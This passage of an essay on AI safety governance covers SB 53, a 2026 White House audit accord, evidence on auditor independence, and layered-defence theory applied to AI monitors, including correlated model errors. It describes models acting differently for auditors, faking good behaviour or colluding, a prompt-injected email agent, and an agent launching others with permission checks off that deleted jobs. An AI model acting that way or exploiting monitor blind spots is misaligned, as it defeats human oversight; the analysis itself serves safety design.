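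A company that must obey its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it. SB 53 addresses this only by requiring the company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Such a rule could have led companies to explain some of the changes that Stelling and colleagues found unexplained, but it would not have prevented those changes.

The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Lawsuits may create some pressure to fix smaller problems. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack argue that the incident's autonomous nature is not a sufficient defence.

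### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies should establish four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
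3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor in place of internal audit. Two of the layers must make sure problems get fixed, which is encouraging because a company could otherwise satisfy the accord just by writing reports. The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

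| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

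There is no deadline for an auditor to finish, and the companies did not commit to one for fixing what an auditor finds. The order of the dates is also a problem. A company that hires its auditor on December 31 could hold its board meeting a month later, but even the quick, limited reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, so the committee might have no audit results to discuss. The auditor might also start work before the company has written the standards for its controls, and would then have to use another standard or wait.

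The commitment to hold a board meeting is particularly weak. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold one. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the government had announced no way to enforce it. If a company misses a date, the most likely consequence is bad publicity, which is easier to create when the dates are public.

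### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The accord also fails to define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to an audit so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the concern is reasonable.

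Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed experts who doubted that such evaluators would stay impartial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said auditors need access to people more than to documents, but find it hard to criticise staff who have become almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Amodei would let Anthropic redact sensitive information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable, but Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

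These are opinions about how auditors might behave. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that measured what auditors did in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to submit yearly pollution audits to its regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI companies can under the accord.

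The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the selection of more honest auditors does not fully explain the difference. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

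This is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect can produce badly misleading reports. It's less clear which change helped most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The regulator could also punish factories, or even close them, which gave the factories a reason to respond to an honest report. The White House accord gives nobody that power. More truthful auditors would give an AI company's board better information, but the board would still have to act on it.

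Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. A second technician can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but there is no agreed test for whether a company's safeguards against loss of control are adequate. The model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that frontier models changed their behavior depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs.

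A second experiment tested whether outside inspections reduce harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examines workplace inspections in California. Studies of inspections are usually hard to interpret because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, when its injury rate would probably fall even without a visit. But California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries to inspect, so the researchers could compare 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

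Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or whether the companies survived.

The inspectors were public employees who could impose fines and order employers to fix hazards, and the employers neither chose nor paid them. The study did not compare them with private auditors, so it cannot show that public inspectors are better. It does show that an inspection can reduce actual injuries, and the evidence on company-paid AI audits has not established a comparable effect. The result applies most directly to frequent harms, such as unwanted purchases or leaks of private data, because researchers could not easily detect a 9.4% fall in catastrophes that may never have happened before.

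AI companies could copy much of the Gujarat system without a new law by paying into a common fund, letting an independent body assign the auditors, and having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a dedicated fund for some of this work. Finding enough auditors would be harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and many of the people with those skills work for the companies that need auditing.

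## When do several layers of defence protect better than one?

An auditor who finds that every control at an AI company usually works may still not know how well the company is protected, because that also depends on whether the controls tend to fail at the same time. AI developers rely on several imperfect safeguards. OpenAI lists layered defence, or "defence in depth", among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind applies the idea to misuse, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

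### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

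Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects usually don't last long. Latent conditions result from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. In the Uber crash, the operator committed an active failure by watching a video, and the company had created a latent condition by deciding to put only one person in each car. It is hard to predict exactly what the next mistake will be, but people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident.

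Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the Swiss cheese model to an evening in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested comparing the planes to slices of cheese.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers put numbers on the same idea with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Its popularity has grown greatly since the Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on it in 2001, according to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), a set of training slides, divides the method into five steps:

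1. Choose a scenario, which consists of one cause and one consequence.
2. Estimate how many times a year the triggering event happens.
3. Identify the independent layers of protection, and estimate how likely each is to fail when needed.
4. Calculate the risk of the scenario.
5. Compare the result with the risk the company is willing to tolerate.

For a scenario with three layers, the calculation in the fourth step is:

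accidents per year = triggers per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

where each P is the probability that one layer fails. Suppose the email agent receives ten messages a year with hidden instructions to forward a customer's invoices. A mail filter, the model's training and a rule that the customer must approve attachments each fail one time in ten. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century.

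That answer is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. For example, someone might accidentally start the agent in its test configuration, with an early version of the model and with the filter and the approval rule switched off. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happens with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and each layer also fails separately with a probability of about 0.09. The probability that all three fail is then approximately:

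0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

With ten triggers a year, the company should expect about 0.107 accidents a year, or about one every nine years. That is roughly eleven times the rate from the first calculation, even though each layer on its own is just as reliable as before.

The shared cause now produces 93% of the accidents, which changes what the company should spend its money on.

| Change | Probability that every layer fails | Accidents per year |
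|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.01 + 0.09³ | 0.107 |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared cause also disables | 0.01 + 0.09⁴ | 0.101 |
| Halve the separate failures of all three layers | 0.01 + 0.045³ | 0.101 |
| Halve the shared cause | 0.005 + 0.09³ | 0.057 |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared cause cannot affect | (0.01 + 0.09³) × 0.1 | 0.011 |

A fourth layer that shares the weakness prevents about 6% of the accidents, while an equally reliable layer without the weakness prevents 90%. Testing the new layer alone could not show whether it shares the weakness.

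Common-cause failures also happen in practice. On the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, a single setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

### Programs that failed together

One way to avoid shared weaknesses is to have different people build each layer. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a voting system accepts the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input.

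John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. For the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

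The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

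All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from students at the same university learning the same bad habits. In one case, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The specification did not cause these mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, two well-tested layers could have fewer faults than two untested ones but share a larger proportion of them.

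The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what the researchers had done. The original conclusion was fairly modest, that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than they would appear from multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

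A company can't easily prove that its layers of defence fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. US aviation uses limits such as less than one failure in a billion hours. To be 95% confident that joint failures are that rare, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

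Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program. Language models have made programs much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with multiple versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more faults than the students' programs did.

### When extra protection backfires

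Shared failures make an extra layer less useful, but it can also make a system more dangerous. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this possibility after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could produce less security in three ways:

- **Shared failures.** A guard who secretly works for the attackers can defeat the others, and a larger force is more likely to include one.
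- **Shirking.** Guards may be less careful if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder.
- **Greater risk-taking.** Managers who feel better protected may accept dangers they would otherwise have avoided.

All three could happen at an AI company. An engineer with access to every monitor could disable them all. A person reviewing an agent's code may read it less carefully after two automated monitors have passed it. A company may also take more risks because it has added a layer, and the added risk can outweigh the layer's benefit. If the company adds a third layer that fails one time in ten, and therefore lets its email agent handle twenty times as many messages from strangers, the number of accidents will double.

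In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that guards affect each other's performance but questions how strong the effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard reduces it by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack under each assumption.

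| Number of guards | Lose 15 percentage points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Going by the first column, a site should hire two guards, and going by the last, at least four. Bunn found no public data showing which is closer to the truth. Bunn considers a proportional loss more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and presumably their managers don't believe that six guards are useless.

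More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which limits what a single traitor can do. But Bunn adds dangers that Sagan did not mention. A site that expands its guard force quickly may overwork its existing guards or hire people without checking their backgrounds properly, and there was some evidence that American plants had done both.

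Bunn suggests settling the question with mock attacks, which nuclear sites already carry out. An AI developer could similarly plant faulty code in its normal work and compare how often reviewers catch it when they know a monitor has already checked it and when they don't.

Safeguards also face intelligent attackers, who may think of a method that the designers did not. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) works best for triggers that occur at a known rate, like a leaking valve, but an attacker can keep trying. If three independent layers together let through one attempt in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore needs to notice repeated attempts and respond to them.

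### Perrow's argument about complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more pessimistic argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that his argument depends on two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects many others. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators work out what is happening.

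Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, or "normal". Adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem because it makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

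Dulac and colleagues agree with much of Perrow's diagnosis but reject his conclusion, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the connections between its parts. They can limit the damage without predicting every cause, just as lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

Other researchers point to organisations that seem to run complex operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Reason considers these "high reliability organisations" a model for hospitals. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. If that is right, the example supports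 Perrow's account of what makes systems dangerous but also shows how to make them safer.

Some AI agents have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. On Anthropic's computing cluster, an agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs before anyone noticed. Adding a monitor for each agent would have given the company more to watch and maintain. Limiting the agents to their own jobs would have loosened the coupling without relying on anyone to recognise a dangerous action in time.

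### Leveson's criticism of chains of events

Leveson also objects to a more basic assumption behind layered defence, that an accident is a chain of events, most of them failures of a part or a person. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that engineers usually explain accidents this way, and then try to prevent them by making the parts more reliable or by adding safeguards to break the chain.

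This approach misses accidents in which nothing breaks. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement generated false signals. The software registered them as a landing and switched off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed. A backup computer running the same software would also have switched off the engines.

Describing an accident as a chain of events also leaves out slow changes that weaken several layers together. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, cost cutting and political pressure had led managers to turn off refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce the workforce. Investigators can name a worker's mistake as the trigger, but Leveson argues that without it, another mistake would have set off the accident. Cost cutting was a common cause that made several layers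 more likely to fail.

Redundancy can also add faults. NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and all the software problems NASA detected came from the system added to manage the two versions.

In later work, Leveson called the Swiss cheese model another version of the "domino" model from the early 1930s, in which one event knocks over the next. Leveson also objected that it assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up partly by chance. Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason, arguing that the model covers senior managers' decisions as well as frontline actions, and that Reason regarded it as a model of a whole system. They also argue that Leveson misread the model by treating a worker's unsafe act as the final event, when the final event is the accident. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model but had never meant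 it as that kind of scientific theory.

Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some critics had reputations to build or consulting services to sell. But Reason also worked as a consultant, and we can't tell who is right from either side's motives.

The two sides disagree less about common causes than their argument suggests. Reason's latent conditions include management decisions that open long-lasting holes in the defences, and one such decision could weaken several layers. But the Swiss cheese drawing doesn't show this, and people read it in different ways. In a 2005 survey of health professionals that Larouzee and Le Coze describe, most respondents understood that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier as a way to do this. The model is a useful reminder that single safeguards fail, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates without first looking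 for connections between them.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

AI companies increasingly use one model to check another, so it matters whether models have the same blind spots. Several studies have measured this with exam questions.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 of the questions, every model was wrong. Each of those questions offered nine wrong answers, so if the models had picked among these at random, only about 23% of them would have agreed on the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Some of this agreement came from errors in the test, which marked a reasonable answer as wrong.

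*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They agreed substantially more often if they came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture. More worryingly, they also agreed more often if both were accurate. A better monitor may therefore miss fewer attacks than the weak one it replaces, but a larger share of the attacks it misses could also fool the agent.

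*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99.6% of the time.

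More encouragingly for safety, the same study found that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. All of them failed together on only 1.6%, while the best model alone failed on 9.5%. This doesn't help much in an exam, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. But a company can let any one monitor stop an agent, and then an attack succeeds only if every monitor misses it. The disadvantage is more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently flagged 2% of harmless actions by mistake, together they would interrupt 26% of harmless actions.

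None of these studies tested monitors on dangerous actions, and a model that doesn't know Colombian law may still recognise an attempt to steal code. The results also don't show how often an AI monitor and a human reviewer miss the same things. They are good evidence against treating two language models as independent layers, but a company would have to measure how often its own monitors fail on the same cases.

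### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about the methods that developers use, or might use, to make a model behave safely in the first place. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

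They compared seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides who won.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and change the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.
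- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and developers then train a stronger model on the combined result.

Dung and Mai considered whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Developers might be unwilling to pay for safety. AI capabilities might become extreme or increase suddenly. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or it might collude with other models. Training on a narrow task might make it misbehave much more widely. Checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it. A model might also draw dangerous lessons from its safety training and apply them in new situations.

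The table counts the failure conditions that some pairs have in common, according to their ratings.

| Pair of techniques | Shared failure conditions |
|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation | 6 of 7 |
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 of 7 |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 of 7 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 of 7 |

The three techniques in the first two rows are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share most of their weaknesses, so a developer that used all three would have fewer than three effective layers of defence. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair, because the only condition under which both might fail is that a model draws dangerous lessons from its training. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice with the most capable models, or that it fits well with the usual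 way of training them.

Dung and Mai reached these ratings by argument, not by experiment, and describe them as highly uncertain. Their ratings for iterated amplification and Scientist AI are particularly unsettled. For example, they rate iterated amplification as safe from faked good behaviour and from collusion in their summary table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The counts also weight all conditions equally, although sharing one very likely condition could be worse than sharing five unlikely ones.

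The comparison covers only ways of training or designing a model, not monitoring, testing or organisational controls. Dung and Mai think those are promising additional layers because they work so differently from training and design. For instance, a rule that blocks an agent's access to the company's code does not depend on whether the agent's training succeeded.

### What should a gap analysis ask about each pair of layers?

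The table in a gap analysis normally records whether each control exists, has an owner and has passed a recent test. For severe risks, the analyst should also examine the controls in pairs. Six controls make only 15 pairs. For example, the company with the web-browsing agent might rely on an AI monitor and a human reviewer to stop the agent from sending out private data.

| Question about the pair | An answer that should worry the analyst |
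|---|---|
| Could one event disable both? | Starting the agent in test mode turns off the monitor and skips the review |
| Do both depend on the same model, data or supplier? | The monitor is a copy of the agent's model, and the reviewer uses the same model for advice |
| Do both rely on the same information? | The reviewer sees only the monitor's summary |
| Did the same people design or test both? | One team tested both with the same list of attacks |
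| Does either take less care because of the other? | The reviewer approves anything the monitor has passed |
| Has the company taken more risk because it has both? | The product team gave the agent access to customer files after adding the monitor |
| If one failed, how would anyone notice? | Only a leak would reveal it |

It matters how quickly someone notices that a layer has failed, because until it is repaired, only the other layer offers protection. A monitor that breaks once a year is out of action about 0.3% of the time if engineers repair it within a day, but half the time if nobody notices for six months.

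The analyst should also test the two layers on the same cases. Suppose a red team stages 1,000 attacks, of which the monitor misses 100 and the reviewer misses 100. If the two failed independently, about 10 attacks would get past both. If 40 do, the analyst should use a joint failure rate of 4% in the risk calculation instead of 1%. To get these numbers, the company has to show the reviewer all 1,000 attacks, including those the monitor caught. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the red team tried. Someone should then check what the 40 cases have in common and give the next layer to people who can build it without the same weakness.

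## What do other hazardous industries show about layered defences?

Staged attacks on a monitor and a reviewer show how often both fail, but not how much real harm they prevent together. Hospitals, airlines, power plants and factories have used layered defences and formal risk management for decades, and researchers have measured the outcomes for their patients, passengers and workers.

The table ranks the industries by the quality of their best evidence. Randomised trials are the most reliable, because chance decides who gets the safeguard. Comparisons of similar organisations with and without a safeguard come next, followed by long-term trends, in which many things changed at once. Accident investigations explain one failure in detail but don't show how often the same safeguards worked.

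| Industry | Best evidence on outcomes | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Randomised trials | Added layers, such as a second person's check |
| Workplaces in general | Comparisons of sites with and without a safety certificate | Formal management |
| Aviation | A fifty-year trend, and simulations of warning systems | Both together in the trend, added layers in the simulations |
| Nuclear power | Records of close calls and equipment failures | Added layers |
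| Oil, gas and chemicals | Accident investigations, and tests of single barriers | Added layers, and the management that let them decay |

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that the patient received any needed antibiotics in the past hour, and count the sponges. The checklist adds a layer of defence against simple mistakes. It also requires team members to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong, so part of its effect may come from better teamwork.

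Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

The study had no control group, so something else might have improved at the same time. The researchers kept it under a year to make that less likely. The staff also knew about the study, which may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, but the unobserved teams still knew that somebody was collecting data on their patients.

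The figures from individual hospitals make it hard to say what the checklist did. At one hospital, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That share didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Team briefings might explain this, but the researchers couldn't measure how well staff carried them out. The cause is easier to guess at another hospital, where the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Without that hospital, overall complications would have fallen from about 10% to 7%.

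A much larger study found almost no improvement after hospitals adopted surgical checklists. Hospitals in Ontario adopted them between 2008 and 2010 because the health ministry planned to publish how often each one used them. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario*, compared the three months before the change with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. High-risk groups, such as elderly and emergency patients, improved no more than other patients.

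The Ontario study is big enough to rule out a benefit close to the near-halving of deaths at the eight hospitals, but not a small benefit. If the fall in deaths in Ontario was real, the checklist saved about one life per 1,700 operations, which would be good value for something so cheap.

It is also unclear how many Ontario teams used the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, which was never below 98% from mid-2010, and the province did not require team training. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, covers an editorial on the study by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77%, but only for patients with a complete checklist. Much of that gap probably has another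 explanation, since a team treating a patient who is bleeding heavily is more likely both to skip the checklist and to lose the patient.

The best evidence comes from *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015), a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist a few weeks apart, in random order, so for much of the trial some were using it while others weren't yet. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The complication rates are much higher than Ontario's partly because this trial also counted minor complications.

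Those figures leave out 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist. The same kind of selection makes the Dutch result hard to interpret, but it matters little here, because complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, instead of 8.4, with those operations included. A bigger worry is that the trial had only five groups and the mix of patients changed. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total without the checklist and 55% with it. The effect was still large after statistical adjustment for this and other differences.

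*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% after Scotland introduced checklists nationwide. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme.

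Checklists probably reduce complications when surgical teams go through them properly. The evidence that they reduce deaths is weaker. The Ontario result suggests that ordering hospitals to use a checklist and asking them whether they did may achieve very little.

### A second person's check

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. This is close to the simplest kind of layered defence, in which a second layer repeats the first. Each nurse is supposed to verify the drug, the dose and other details independently. In a "primed" check, the first nurse instead tells the second what to expect.

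*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulated medicine rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs making independent checks caught 77.7%.

A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors, and pairs of nurses missed 22%. If the two nurses in a pair had failed independently, they would both have missed only about 11%, so adding the second nurse delivered roughly half of the expected benefit.

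Only experienced nurses benefited, too, catching 82.5% of errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years of experience caught 67% in pairs and 73% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did noticeably worse as the first checker in a pair than alone. The researchers call this social loafing, which Sagan feared would happen among guards at nuclear sites. More than half of the simulated doses contained an error, which gave the nurses good reason to stay alert. They might be less careful on a real ward, where most doses are correct.

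*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports that nurses on real wards seldom made independent checks. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, where policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses carried one out for more than 93% of them, a rate that would have satisfied an auditor reading the records. But only 36 of the checks, 1% of the required total, were independent, and nearly all the others were primed.

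Required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. But nurses skipped or didn't finish the check for only 231 of the doses that required one, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. When the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to do it. That may be because they asked for a second opinion when something looked wrong, or because the nurses who asked were more careful in general.

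Urgency doesn't seem to make people check better. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that had been made by the time of the double check but had not yet reached the simulated patient. The double check stopped none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and didn't notice the error.

Other studies also suggest a small and unreliable benefit. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found in a simulation that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses but still missed many. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 without. Westbrook and colleagues timed a double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.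 If these figures applied to the same ward, each error avoided would take about 120 hours of checking, which might be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for vitamins.

Nobody seems to know how much harm double-checking medication prevents. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, and none had measured changes in harm to patients.

A second opinion from a doctor looks more promising. A trial at six French emergency departments, *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), randomised when doctors would systematically cross-check each other's cases. Adverse events affected 6.4% of the 840 patients whose doctors cross-checked and 10.7% of the 840 others, according to JournalFeed's *CHARMED RCT*. However, Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may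 decrease adverse events*, point out that most of the reduction was in near misses, so the effect on injuries is less certain. The result may be better because a doctor who hears about a case can suggest a diagnosis the first doctor hadn't considered, while a nurse who rereads a label mostly repeats what the first nurse did.

### Certificates for safety management

The checklist and the double check are layers close to the patient, whereas OHSAS 18001, a standard for health and safety at work, covers formal management. A certified company has to identify its hazards, assess the risks, and set up and measure controls, and an independent auditor has to confirm that it does. The standard requires processes and procedures but not a particular level of safety. The newer international standard ISO 45001 is based on it.

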